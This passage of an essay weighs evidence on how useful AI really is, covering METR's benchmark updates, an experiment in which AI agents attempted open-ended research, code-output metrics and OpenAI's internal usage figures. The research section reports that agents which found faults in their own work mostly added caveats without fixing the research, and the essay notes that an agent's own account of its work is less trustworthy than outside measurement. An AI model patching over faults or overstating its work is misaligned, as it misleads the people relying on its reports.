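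In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used Naam's comparison to answer a critic who had extrapolated short timelines from METR's benchmark and similar measures.

### Research without an answer key

METR has tried to make its tests more like real research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results on 20 November. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI systems continued to improve quickly at work that a computer can check. METR also asked the systems to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

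AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment based on two unpublished papers. AI agents received the main question of each paper, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to answer it. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

The agents proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When their own automated reviews found faults, they mostly added caveats without changing the research. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to estimate a failure rate. But the unspent budgets and abandoned ideas appear in the agents' logs and don't depend on the reviewers' taste.

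Researchers could ask agents to match a recent human discovery that the agents had not seen, such as a better way of training AI models, and measure how much of the improvement they achieved. This would depend less on reviewers' taste. The measurement would also be safer to trust than an agent's own account of its work, especially for research that takes an expert days to check.

### From code to finished software

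More code is valuable only if it leads to something people want. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) doubles. The firm could check the quality of these changes by tracking the share that it later reverses.

A steady share of reversed changes would be evidence against the suspicion that the developers had just produced twice as much bad code. But a developer who has to double the number of changes can split one large change into two small ones, and a pointless change may not be harmful enough for anyone to reverse it.

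The gain may also shrink at later stages of the process. If the same firm's releases of finished software rise by only 25%, each release involves 1.6 times as much coding activity as before (2 ÷ 1.25).

People still have to decide what to build, test it and agree that it is ready, so a large gain in coding can lead to only a small gain in releases, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption would predict. Some of the extra activity could make each release better, but treating the doubling of coding activity as the gain to software users would probably overestimate that gain.

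OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any earlier month since it began counting in January 2025. But the company notes that its computing power had also grown, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks in its research.

### What spending on AI shows

OpenAI's researchers behave as if their agents are very useful. In October 2026, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost a customer $2,400, 62% more than in September. In answer to separate questions in an internal poll, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the newest model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024.

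These answers show how much the researchers value the tools, but not how much the tools help. The programmers in METR's first trial would presumably also have paid to keep AI, since they believed it was saving them time. OpenAI's researchers have better tools and months of daily practice, so they are less likely to be mistaken about whether the tools help at all. But they don't pay for the tools themselves, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

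Customers outside the companies pay for AI, and the leading AI companies' revenue in 2025 was nearly double the median forecast. Pro-innovation bias should have made forecasters expect too many buyers, but they underestimated spending. Firms can buy AI for prestige or because they wrongly expect a gain, but that explanation becomes less convincing the longer they keep paying, because they can easily cancel a subscription. It was much harder for a Skolt herder who had sold his reindeer to buy a snowmobile to replace the animals.
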